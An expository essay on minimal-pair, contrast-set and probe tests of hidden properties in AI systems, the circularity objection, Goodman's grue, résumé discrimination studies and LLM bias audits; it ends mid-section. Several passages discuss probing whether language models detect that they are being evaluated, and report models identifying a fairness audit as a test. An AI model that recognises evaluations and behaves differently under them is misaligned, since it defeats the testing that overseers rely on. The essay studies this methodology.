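# Minimal-pair and contrast-set tests of hidden properties in AI systems, and the circularity objection

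## What these tests claim to show, and why the claim may be circular

A minimal-pair test compares an AI system's responses to two inputs that differ, as far as the tester can manage, in only one respect. If the responses differ, the tester attributes the difference to that respect. Researchers use the method to study properties that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a language model (a program that assigns probabilities to text and generates text from them) follows a rule of grammar, distinguishes true statements from false ones, or can tell a safety test from ordinary use. These properties are latent, meaning researchers infer them from behaviour or from the numbers inside the system. A hidden category is one kind of latent property, a sorting of inputs that the system itself makes and that governs its responses.

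The method looks like an ordinary controlled experiment, and it takes little effort, since the tester only has to write a second sentence that differs from the first in one respect. But the tester has to choose that respect and decide which other differences to suppress. According to the circularity objection, nobody can make these choices without already assuming the structure that the test should reveal. If the objection is right, a positive result shows that the system and the tester agree on the tester's examples, but not whether the system sorts inputs the way the tester does.

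### Pairs, sets and probes

Minimal pairs come from linguistics, where "pat" and "bat" form one because they differ by a single sound. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) credits Marvin and Linzen with bringing them to the systematic testing of language models in 2018. It also describes the usual measure, in which a model passes an item if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence than to the ungrammatical one. An example based on *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) pairs "The teacher who met the students is smart" with the same sentence using "are". The verb should agree with "teacher", but "students" is closer to it. A model that encodes the sentence's hierarchical structure should favour "is", while one that goes by the nearest noun should favour "are". The 2023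 paper calls the comparison safe because only the verb's number changes, so no other information can interfere. It also acknowledges that not every construction has such close pairs.

A contrast set extends the minimal pair to a small group. The tester takes one item from an existing test and edits it several times, each time just enough to change the correct answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) start from a pair of photographs and a true sentence about them, which describes two chow dogs of similar colour and pose standing face to face. Changing the dogs to cats, or "two" to "three", makes the sentence false but leaves nearly all of its wording the same. A model gets credit for the set only if it answers every item correctly.

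Other tests examine a system's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. A chatbot computes many thousands of them before the first word of its answer appears. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict some property of the input from these activations. For example, one could record activations for a thousand polite messages and a thousand rude ones, fit a probe on most of them, and check whether it classifies the rest correctly.

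A common variant needs no fitting. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) describes how researchers use it to look for a model's sense of being tested. They average the activations over prompts that announce an evaluation, average them again over prompts that read like ordinary use, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a vector whose direction researchers take to represent the concept, and they score a new input by how far its activations lie along that direction. This kind of probe depends on a contrast just as much as a sentence pair does, because someone has to write the two groups of prompts.

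### Three conclusions from one difference

Suppose a tester sends a model the same question with and without the line "This is an exam", and the answers differ. The narrowest conclusion is that changing this feature of the input changes the output. The experiment shows this directly, at least for the prompts tried, if the tester repeated them enough times to rule out chance. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classes minimal pairs as interventions on a model's input, and an intervention supports that narrow causal claim.

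A bolder conclusion is that the system treats exams as one category and everything else as another, and would continue to do so with exams that look nothing like those in the experiment. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that high accuracy on a syntactic task does not straightforwardly entail the corresponding competence, since shallow heuristics may produce the same score. Gardner and colleagues accept a stricter limit for their own method, writing that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power": failures show that a model's sorting differs from the correct one, but successes cannot confirm that the two agree, because nobody can label every input close to a given item.

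A stronger claim still is that the system has an internal state that stands for the category. Responses can follow a category without any such state, if several unrelated cues happen to produce the same sorting. Conversely, a probe can read from the activations a property that plays no part in producing the output. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If the activations at some layer of a network predict whether the model will turn down a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but this does not establish that the model represents refusal there. Altering the activations and seeing the refusal rate change supports a causal claim (researchers have done the same with grammatical number and with names), though it does not show that the altered part is *the* refusal mechanism. In a pilot study, they annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly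 half were worded in a way that could be read as claiming more than the reported method supports. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its findings.

Certifying a hidden category means establishing that the system has it. Results that are merely consistent with the system having the category don't establish this, and the circularity objection depends on that difference.

### The circle, step by step

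Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that measurement requires a prior theory of which properties to hold constant and which to vary. Such a theory exists for the fragility of a glass, which depends mainly on the force of the blow. They argue that no mature theory specifies which features of a situation matter for AI systems, and that nobody yet knows, for instance, which cues most strongly elicit deception.

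The circularity objection starts from that gap. It does not seem to have a standard statement in the AI literature. The version here is reconstructed from disputes about particular tests and draws on the older argument over whether a résumé experiment can vary race alone.

1. To show that a system has a hidden category, a test must vary the category and hold fixed everything else that could affect the response.
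2. For this the tester needs a division of the inputs' features into those that belong to the category and those that make up the rest.
3. The division that counts is the system's own, because a hidden category is a sorting that the system itself makes.
4. Before the test, the system's division is unknown. Finding it is the purpose of the test.
5. So the tester supplies a division, from theory, intuition or ordinary language.
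6. The result is therefore evidence about the system's category only on the assumption that the system's division matches the tester's, and that is at least part of what the test was meant to establish.

The circularity objection applies to the inference from a change in output to a hidden category or internal state, not to the observation that the output changed when the tester added a sentence. Its conclusion is only that the test presupposes something. Whether that presupposition ruins the evidence is a separate question, since ordinary measurement also presupposes a good deal.

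Published tests support the claim that testers supply the division themselves. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presents the same task as a user's request for help and as an item in a benchmark (a standardised test for AI systems). The pairs match in style, length and topic, so the paper infers that the probe is unlikely to have captured unrelated features. But a human reader would think of those differences, and a network may be sensitive to others beyond those the pairs control for.

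Gardner and colleagues' definition of a contrast set has the same dependence. They define a contrast set around an item *x* as a sample of inputs *x′*, with their correct labels, for which *d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε, where *d* measures the distance between two inputs and ε is a small number. There is no agreed *d* for language, so they rely on experts to write edits that are similar but meaningfully different, and the experts' sense of similarity may or may not match the model's. Noël finds that the average-and-subtract method leaves a similar choice open, because many wordings could count as announcing an evaluation and nothing determines which to use. When identical tasks were wrapped in 36 combinations of wording, the wording affected both the score and whether it rose or fell as models got larger.

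Voudouris and colleagues come closest to naming the problem. They insist that testers define the relevant features in advance and independently of how the system performs, because otherwise the test could become circular, with "difficult" meaning only "what this system gets wrong". Their rule keeps the system's results from influencing the tester's definitions, but the circularity objection concerns the influence of those definitions on how the results are interpreted. A tester who follows the rule fully still uses a human division of features to test for the system's own.

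### Holding too little fixed, and too much

A tester can err in two ways when choosing which features to vary and which to hold fixed. One is to hold too little fixed, which can leave a confound, a feature that varies together with the feature under test and could explain the result. For example, exam questions often come with lettered options and user requests rarely do, so a probe that separates the two groups may be detecting only the lettered options.

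The natural fix is to match the two prompts more closely, but this can go too far. Suppose the tester gives both prompts the same lettered options, then the same impersonal tone, then the same kind of question, with one correct answer and nothing at stake for the person asking. The only remaining difference may be a single word in a heading. If the system recognised exams by exactly the features that the tester has equalised, then the tester has removed part of what the test was meant to detect, and a finding of no difference would be an artefact of the matching.

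Which mistake the tester has made depends on whether lettered options are, for this system, part of what makes something an exam, and the tester doesn't know whether they are. Adding controls reduces one risk but increases the other, so a pair that looks tidier to a human reader is not necessarily a better test of the system.

### Counting the rules that survive

A toy example shows exactly how much a bad contrast weakens a test. Each prompt has two yes/no features, "is a test" and "is multiple choice", so there are four kinds of prompt. The system either raises a flag or doesn't, and it always responds the same way to the same kind of prompt. A response rule specifies whether the system raises a flag for each of the four kinds, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules.

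If a system flags multiple-choice tests but not free-form requests from users, the comparison has changed two features at once: the format, and whether the input is a test. It covers only two of the four combinations of these features. The system could flag or ignore each of the other two, so 2² = 4 rules fit the result.

| Rule | Multiple-choice test | Free-form test | Multiple-choice request | Free-form request |
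|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag tests | yes | yes | no | no |
| Flag multiple choice | yes | no | yes | no |
| Flag only if both features are present | yes | no | no | no |
| Flag if either feature is present | yes | yes | yes | no |

A proper minimal pair is better, but by less than one might expect. Both prompts are multiple choice, and only one is a test. This pair also covers two cells, so four rules still fit the results, as before. "Flag multiple choice" is ruled out, but "flag tests" is not the only rule left. The system might instead flag only multiple-choice tests, everything except multiple-choice prompts that aren't tests, or any prompt where the two features are both present or both absent. The pair establishes that being a test matters when the prompt is multiple choice, but it provides no evidence about free-form prompts.

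A crossed design includes every combination of the features. With all four cells filled, one rule survives.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built such a crossing with real prompts and fitted probes to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model. A probe trained on the usual contrast, benchmark questions against chat messages, labelled 94.5% of user requests in benchmark format as evaluation, but none of the free-form evaluation prompts. This nearly matches the table's row for "flag multiple choice". A probe trained on all four cells mislabelled only 7.2% of the reformatted requests and correctly labelled every free-form evaluation prompt. The rule the first probe learned may not be one the model uses, and Devbunova does not claim that the model itself lacks a sense of being evaluated.

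The crossing singles out one rule only among rules that use the listed features. If a third feature that nobody wrote down always matches "is a test", there are eight cells and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The same experiment fills only four of the cells, because tests without the third feature and requests with it never turn up, so 2⁴ = 16 rules remain. These include "flag tests" and "flag whatever has the third feature". In general, *n* yes/no features allow 2^(2^*n*) rules, and an experiment that fills *k* cells leaves 2^(2^*n* − *k*) of them. With two unlisted features, 4,096 rules remain. Four filled cells always cut the number of rules to a sixteenth, so the tester is left with a single rule only because the list had two features, which allow only 16 rules.

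One candidate for the unlisted feature in Devbunova's data is the source of the prompts. Every deployment prompt in the four cells began as a query in ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with a chatbot. The evaluation prompts came from three benchmarks for the structured cell and a dialogue dataset called MuTual for the free-form one, so source matches the label throughout. The improved probe may have found the evaluation context, as Devbunova concludes, or some feature of ShareGPT text, and these four cells cannot separate the two. Too much matching can also remove most of what makes a prompt a test. The free-form evaluation cell consists of the opening lines of MuTual dialogues without their questions or answer options, so little in them still makes them a test. Devbunova treats this cell as an approximation.

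Rule-counting treats every rule as equally plausible, which nobody believes. For example, a network that flags prompts whenever two unrelated features agree would be surprising. Researchers rely heavily on such judgements in real experiments, but the judgements come from background knowledge, not from the filled cells.

### Goodman's riddle

Nelson Goodman made the general point in 1955 with an invented word, "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if it is examined before a certain time *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. If every emerald examined before *t* is green, then every one is also grue. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, although the two imply different colors for the next emerald examined. We can define infinitely many predicates like this, so any finite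 set of evidence fits many categories. In the toy example, "has the third feature" is to "is a test" roughly as grue is to green.

Whether a colour word's definition mentions a time depends on which words the speaker starts with, so the time in the definition of "grue" does not show that grue is artificial. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which covers things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise, would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and bleen otherwise". Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, uses this symmetry against Goodman. The argument that no account of induction can favour green works only if the symmetry is perfect, and Norton argues that this dependence defeats what is new in the riddle.

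In tests of AI systems, the symmetry is usually far from perfect. By definition, nobody can observe a difference between grue and green before *t*, but researchers can check for a confound as soon as someone thinks of it. To address the worry about ShareGPT, for example, they can write test questions in the style of ShareGPT queries and take ordinary requests from another source, though this rules out only one confound. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, sets a similar standard for the philosophy of science, where an answer that works only for grue does not count as solving the riddle.

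Goodman also found a difficulty in Rudolf Carnap's attempt to reconstruct qualities such as colours using only similarities among experiences. Carnap's method groups experiences that all resemble one another, and in favourable cases each group consists of the experiences of one colour. But if green never appears without black, every green experience is already in the black group, and the method yields no group for green. Goodman called this the constant companionship difficulty. Joshi and colleagues describe what is in effect a modern case. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns concepts from those changes will not recover either one separately. The evidence then determines only a class of explanations, and to narrow it a researcher has to find or build a case where one changes without the other.

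Goodman's answer to the riddle was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", because people have used it in many more past predictions. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which applies the riddle to deep learning, treats this answer as somewhat pessimistic, since the entrenchment may reflect only historical accident. People find green things alike because recognising them was useful to their ancestors. How a network sorts its inputs depends on its training data and architecture, so a category that seems natural to the tester may be as contrived as grue for the network. Entrenchment can explain why a tester chooses "is a test" over "did not come from ShareGPT", but it gives no reason to expect the same preference in the network.

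## Résumé tests for racial discrimination

Social scientists met the same difficulty earlier, in tests of how employers sort job applications. From July 2001 to May 2002, according to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered 1,300 help-wanted advertisements in the *Boston Globe* and the *Chicago Tribune* with about 5,000 fictitious résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a name typical of either white Americans or African Americans, and counted how many résumés drew a callback for an interview.

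Bertrand and Mullainathan reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) that résumés with white names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with African-American names. Applicants with white names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with African-American names about 15, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*. Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gives the gap as about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%, implying callback rates of roughly 9.7% and 6.5%. The gap was about the same across occupations, industries and employer sizes. A better résumé raised the callback rate more for white names than for African-American names.

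The résumé experiment is a minimal-pair test of a hidden property, whether employers treat Black applicants worse because of race. Because the experimenters assigned the names at random, the two groups of résumés should be alike on average in everything else. But a name that suggests an applicant is Black may also suggest that the applicant is poor. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this confound and found little evidence that employers were inferring social class.

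The study used about four résumés per advertisement, too few to show that any particular employer discriminated. It supports the claim that, across these employers as a group, the name on a résumé changed the chance of a callback. Critics dispute the further claim that *race* changed it.

### A white counterpart for Jamal

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology at Yale, thinks that the usual reading of such studies rests on a mistake about what race is. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), she calls this reading the counterfactual causal model. Under this model, race is like a drug in a clinical trial. Researchers compare two people who are identical except that one is Black and the other is white, and attribute any difference in outcome to race. Older critics objected that nobody can change a person's race in the middle of a police stop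 or a job application. She grants that experimenters can get around this by changing the signs of race. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy changes these signs himself, wearing white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man.

Her own objection comes from the constructivist theory of race, according to which racial categories are products of history and social practice, with no basis in biology. On this theory, slavery, segregated housing and schooling, and immigration law made certain features count as marks of race and gave them their meaning. If those marks also shape how people interpret everything else about an applicant, then changing the race on a résumé changes what the rest of it means, and two applicants cannot be identical except for race.

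Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu later put the objection in terms of causal models. A causal model consists of variables and a rule for how each depends on the others, and it must be *modular*, meaning that an experimenter can set one variable without thereby setting another. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) explains why race seems to break this requirement. If names partly constitute race, then changing a name already partly changes race, just as changing a color from crimson to cyan already changes it from red to blue. It then makes no sense to ask what effect either name or race has while the other is held fixed.

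Suppose a fictitious applicant called Jamal studied at Howard, a historically Black university, and lives in a mostly Black neighbourhood. To test for discrimination, the experimenter needs a white counterpart. This could be a Greg who also went to Howard and lives on the same street, a Greg who went to Harvard and lives on that street, or a Greg who went to Harvard and lives in a mostly white neighbourhood. The experimenter can change or keep each of three features (name, university and address), so 2³ − 1 = 7 résumés differ from Jamal's in at least one of them, and each could produce a different gap in callbacks.

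Someone who thinks race is ancestry and appearance will choose the first Greg, because a university is a qualification and an experimenter should hold qualifications fixed. Others, who think schooling and housing are part of race in the United States, will object that this Greg still has much of Jamal's race and that few white people resemble him. More callback data cannot settle this disagreement, because each pair correctly measures the effect of its own changes, and the experimenter needs a theory of race to decide which pair measures the effect of *race*.

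Mossé and colleagues describe how the United States Supreme Court split over a choice of this kind in *Bostock* in 2020. An employer had fired a gay man, and the Court had to decide whether this was discrimination because of sex. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired. The dissenting judges compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides changed his sex and "nothing else", but the majority kept his attraction to men fixed, while the dissenters kept his attraction to the same sex fixed.

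Kohler-Hausmann's constructivist claim is stronger than the circularity objection, which allows that an AI system may divide its inputs in a definite way that the tester doesn't know. She argues that there is no boundary between race and its surroundings for an experimenter to discover, because calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, which requires reasoning about what the categories are and what is fair. Even if she is right, the 50 percent difference remains a fact about names, and employers may respond to names in a definite way whatever race turns out to be.

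### Perceptions, components and signals

One reply, proposed by Greiner and Rubin in 2011, is to treat the perception of race, rather than race itself, as the cause. This suits a résumé study well, since the applicants don't exist and have no race for an employer to respond to, and the treatment clearly occurs when the employer reads the name. Mossé and colleagues answer that the same problem remains. If schooling is part of race, then perceiving that someone went to Howard is part of perceiving their race, and the experimenter must still decide which perceptions to vary. Following the philosopher Naftali Weinberger, they also question whether rejecting a white applicant in the false belief that he is Black is the same wrong as rejecting a Black applicant because of his race.

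Sen and Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", with components such as names and neighbourhoods, and that discrimination occurs if any of them causes worse treatment. An experimenter can then change one component and make a clear, modest claim about its effect. However, whether that effect counts as racial discrimination depends on which components are in the bundle. An employer might prefer Harvard graduates to Howard graduates whatever their names. The same callbacks would then be evidence of racial discrimination if the bundle includes universities, but only of a preference between universities if it doesn't.

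Kohler-Hausmann raises a different objection, that changing one component of race may also change the others. Mossé and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment that sends so many résumés under the name Jamal to employers in one city that it changes how common they think the name is among Black people. A small experiment probably avoids this problem.

Weinberger's own 2022 proposal treats names as signals of race. A signal comes from the thing it signals and is not part of it, as smoke comes from a fire. An experimenter can therefore test employers with artificial names, just as an engineer can test an alarm with artificial smoke. On this view, the résumé study reveals an effect of race along one path, through names. Weinberger points out that race could be socially constructed without its signals being part of what constitutes it.

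This answers the objection fully only if every feature that might belong to race, including university, wealth and social standing, is treated as a mere signal. That leaves a thin notion of race, limited to ancestry and looks, and Mossé and colleagues complain that this rejects the view that raised the problem. Weinberger also argues that a narrow experiment may isolate a name enough to make modularity a fair working assumption. Mossé and colleagues find this optimistic, and cite evidence collected by Hu that a name alone can change how people interpret an applicant's university, home town and work experience. That evidence weakens the claim that the two applicants are "otherwise identical". It weakens the measurement less, because if an employer thinks less of Howard University after reading "Jamal", that is one way the name lowers the chance of a callback, and random assignment captures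 it.

### The bird that pecks at red things

The replies so far put race and its possible components in one causal model. Mossé, Schechtman, Eberhardt and Icard instead use two models at different levels of detail. They illustrate this with a bird trained to peck at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson card, it pecks both because the card is crimson and because the card is red, and each explanation has its own model.

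1. In the detailed model, a variable for the exact shade (crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise) determines whether the bird pecks.
2. In the simple model, a variable for the broad colour (red or blue) determines whether the bird pecks.
3. An *alignment map* connects them. It is a function that sends values in the detailed model to values in the simple one: here crimson and scarlet go to red, cyan and turquoise go to blue, and pecking stays pecking.
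4. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, whatever would normally have determined it. Painting the card cyan is an intervention on the shade, written do(shade = cyan).
5. There are now two routes to a prediction. The experimenter can paint the card cyan, see what the bird does, and translate the result with the map. Or the experimenter can first translate "paint it cyan" into "make it blue" and ask the simple model what follows.

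If the two routes give the same result for every such intervention, the alignment map is *causally consistent*, and the simple model is a *causal abstraction* of the detailed one. Researchers use the same definition to study neural network activations.

Almost any function can serve as an alignment map, so the test depends mainly on causal consistency. If the bird pecked at crimson cards but ignored scarlet ones, "make it red" would have no single effect, and the map would fail even though people naturally call both shades red. Four shades can be sorted into groups in 15 ways, from one group of four to four groups of one. For the bird as trained, a grouping is causally consistent with its pecking only if it never puts a red shade with a blue one, and 4 of the 15 meet that condition. The data rule out the other 11 but don't decide among these four, so choosing red against blue, the simplest,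 relies on a preference for simplicity.

In the case of race, the detailed model contains a person's ancestry, appearance, name, schooling, neighbourhood and so on. One alignment map sends these to a race, in whatever way a theory of race prescribes. A second map discards everything that doesn't appear on the résumé. If both maps are causally consistent, then swapping résumés measures the effect of race:

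P(callback | do(white)) − P(callback | do(Black)) = P(callback | do(Greg's résumé)) − P(callback | do(Jamal's résumé))

Here P is a probability, and "white" and "Black" stand for the races most common among the people who could have sent each résumé.

This removes the difficulty about modularity. A card can't change from red to blue without changing its shade, but its redness can still make the bird peck. Names can likewise be part of race, because each model has to be modular only within itself. Researchers now have to write down, as a function, the assumption that was previously hidden in their choice of résumés. Critics can then object that a particular feature is missing from the function or doesn't belong in it.

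The map also has testable consequences. If name, university and neighbourhood all belong to race, swapping any of them should have roughly the same effect. Exact agreement is unrealistic, so Mossé and colleagues allow approximate consistency, where the average effect is close to nearly all of the individual effects. Suppose that swapping the name lowers an applicant's chances by 3 percentage points, the university by 1 and the neighbourhood by 8. The average is 4, but it describes none of the three well, and there would be little reason to speak of *the* effect of race on these employers. An experiment that swaps only names measures just one of these effects, so it cannot test whether they are consistent, even though its interpretation depends on that.

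Someone still has to choose the alignment map. Mossé and colleagues say that this choice is partly moral because there is no purely factual boundary between race and its social setting. At one point they expect the map to be largely consistent because it follows a real relation between race and its components, and they would take a large discrepancy as a sign that someone had specified the map wrongly. A researcher who treats every discrepancy this way will never find evidence against the theory behind the map, only reasons to redraw the map. But Mossé and colleagues also leave open whether any plausible map stays consistent across contexts, so the theory could still fail.

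Researchers who agree on the map can still choose different experiments. Suppose a male and a female actor attend the same interviews to test for gender discrimination, both wearing make-up and skirts. Mossé and colleagues argue that an experimenter can accept that dress is part of gender and still hold it fixed, to compare men who defy the norms with women who follow them. They are replying to the objection that dress, as part of gender, should have been varied. Whether the comparison matters depends on who deserves equal treatment. To conclude that there was no discrimination at all, an experimenter would need to examine every comparison that matters.

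The bird's pecking determines which groupings of shades are acceptable, so a consistent map reveals something about how the bird sorts colours. The employer's case differs because the map for race comes from a theory of society. The grouping that best predicts an employer's callbacks might depend only on applicants' names, and not on their universities or neighbourhoods. That grouping would be a hidden category of the employer's, but it need not match race as any theory defines it.

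### Names and dialects in prompts

A language model can evaluate both versions of a résumé for thousands of vacancies, which makes the swap better controlled than it could be with employers. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that matched in education, work history, age and gender. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no". The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted just the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and just the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues suspect that the shift comes from changes in the training that developers give models after the initial training on text.

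These figures describe responses to names. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether the results carry over to other signs of race. They asked three models the same questions about health, salaries and the law, and indicated that the user was Black or white in one of four ways: a first name, an explicit statement, earlier conversations with a member of the group, or, for Black users only, a translation of the question into African American English. The experiment used 14.8 million prompts. It is close to a direct test of causal consistency, though the paper does not use the term, because all four cues are supposed to map to the same race.

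The effect on a model's answers depended on the cue. Tonneau and colleagues recorded how much each cue shifted a model's answer to every question, then correlated the shifts between cues. Different lists of Black names produced almost identical shifts, with a correlation of about 0.99. Names and explicit statements correlated at about 0.84, and dialect correlated with the other cues at only about 0.49. On average, the effects of the Black and white versions of the *same* cue were more strongly correlated (0.98) than those of different cues for the same race (0.66). In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced clearly opposite results about which race got the better outcome. The direction found with a single cue would have differed from the direction found with the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases.

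When Tonneau and colleagues asked OLMo2-7B to guess the user's race, it never answered "Black" on the basis of African American English, yet dialect shifted its advice more than it shifted that of the other two models. A model's guess is weak evidence about its internal states, but the simplest interpretation is that some linguistic features of the dialect affected the advice directly, without an inference about race. As with the universities in the example of Jamal's counterpart, the grammar is a confound, because translating a question into the dialect also changes its formality and reading level. The comparison was also with ordinary standard English, not with a dialect typical of white speakers.

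Results also depend on whether a model sees the two versions separately or together. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intent, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked three models to rate them for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models rated the African American English versions more negatively, and the difference was larger when both tweets appeared together. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found the opposite effect for identical applications with different names. When five models saw the candidates together, they gave them all the same rank every time. But the models also did this when the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about race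 in particular. When asked what the request was for, the models usually answered that it was a test of fairness.

All of these comparisons also need a baseline for how much the output changes after *any* small edit. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When the study left gender alone and paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed its answer in 14.1%. Because the two rates are so close, the first looks like ordinary instability rather than evidence of sensitivity to gender.

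Yang and colleagues explain that every edit is a compound treatment. Changing a patient's gender requires changing words, which have their own effects. They therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text, because paraphrasing more of the text changes more answers. On one set of yes/no questions, the proportion of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrased share of the text rose from 5% to 60%.

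They applied this baseline to MedPerturb, a collection of medical cases on which models had reportedly been sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. Of 120 statistical tests, only 5 showed a larger effect than paraphrasing did. All five concerned exaggerated, "colourful" language in the smaller of two models, and none concerned gender. Rerunning the same prompt would have been too weak a check. Compared with reruns, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model showed an effect, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared when compared with paraphrases.

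Some effects are larger than the paraphrasing baseline. When Yang and colleagues asked whether the patient was male, swapping the patient's gender changed the answer in 87% of cases for one model and 96% for the other, far more often than paraphrasing did. They also gave two models short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by roughly 0.6. The answer rarely changed, because the models' scores were usually far from the point where it would switch, so counting only changed answers would have made the models look almost unbiased.

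A count of changed answers also ignores direction, which matters for the résumé tests. If a model were merely unstable, changing a name should help white and Black candidates about equally often. GPT-3.5-turbo's split of 953 to 443 is too uneven for general instability to explain, even though Gao and colleagues did not compare it with paraphrases. A paraphrase baseline would show whether changing names affects answers more than rewording does, but the tester would still have to determine whether the model was responding to race, social class or something else the names have in common.

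Choosing a paraphrase also takes judgement, because someone has to decide that two wordings mean the same thing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a medical case is guaranteed to preserve its meaning, since a small change can shift the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. If a paraphrase alters the meaning, the baseline rises and real effects become harder to detect. They therefore interpret a negative result as a failure to distinguish the edit from a paraphrase, so the model may still be sensitive to gender.

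## Sentence pairs as a test of grammatical knowledge

Grammar seems easier to test with minimal pairs than race or gender. Linguists agree on many rules of English, and changing one word is often enough to break one of them, as when "The dog is barking" becomes "The dog are barking".

A language model gives every word a probability of coming next, based on the words so far. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. Suppose that after "The dog" a model gives "is" a probability of 0.1 and "are" a probability of 0.001, and that it gives "barking" a probability of 0.02 in either case. "The dog is barking" is then 100 times as probable as "The dog are barking", so the model passes this pair. Its score is the share of pairs it passes, and guessing would give 50%.

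BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, was the standard collection for years. Alex Warstadt and colleagues published it in 2020. It has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs, and each set tests one contrast, such as a kind of agreement. A program built the sentences from templates, so some of the grammatical ones sound odd.

### Messages and mistakes

Probability is different from grammaticality, as Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) illustrate with two examples in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*. "Splat" is a grammatical but improbable continuation of "John would like to eat a freshly made", and "is" is a probable but ungrammatical continuation of "The keys to the cabinet". Researchers therefore need a reason to treat a comparison of probabilities as evidence about grammar.

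Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, derive one from a simple account of how people produce text. A writer has a message *m* in mind and either puts it into words according to the rules of the language (*g* = 1) or makes a mistake (*g* = 0). The probability of a string of words *s* adds up all the ways in which it could have arisen:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m), summed over every message *m* and both values of *g*

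P(m) is the probability that someone wants to convey the message m, P(g | m) is the probability that they make a mistake or avoid one, depending on g, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that they then produce the string s. Hu and colleagues count a choice between equivalent wordings as part of the message, so each message has exactly one grammatical string. A string is ungrammatical if it is not the correct form of any message.

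They then assume that mistakes are rare, with a probability of about ε whatever the message, and that a writer can make *K* different mistakes at any step. For a grammatical string *s* and an ungrammatical string *s′*, the sum reduces to two approximations:

P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) P(m) and P(s′) ≈ (ε/K) P(m′)

Here *m′* is the most likely message behind the ungrammatical string. If the two messages are the same, P(m) cancels and the grammatical string is more probable by a factor of (1 − ε)K/ε. With ε = 0.01 and *K* = 10, the factor is 990. If the messages differ, the ungrammatical string can be more probable, but with these values only if its message is more than 990 times as probable as the grammatical string's.

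Their definition of a minimal pair follows from this. One string must be the correct form of some message *m*, and the other, s′, must be ungrammatical. Anyone who knew that s′ contained a mistake should be almost certain that the writer meant *m*: P(m | s′, g = 0) > 1 − δ for some small δ. The two strings must also differ by a single mistake.

For example, Hu and colleagues combine "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges" into eight strings. Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". GPT-2 may still have learned agreement, because people write about one moon far more often than about several, and a common message with a grammatical mistake can be more probable than a rare message without one.

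GPT-2 has failed a test here only if those two strings are a minimal pair. Hu and colleagues match each grammatical string with every ungrammatical one that differs from it by one word, which gives seven minimal pairs among the eight strings, including this one. Their formal definition is stricter because it requires near certainty about the intended message. "The moon emerge" is one mistake away from both "The moon emerges" and "The moons emerge", and nobody can be almost certain that both messages were intended. If the writer probably meant a single moon, only "The moon emerges" is a proper partner, and GPT-2's result comes from an unfair comparison. But to rule the comparison unfair, the tester has to judge what the faulty string was meant to convey.

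### Three predictions and 280,000 pairs

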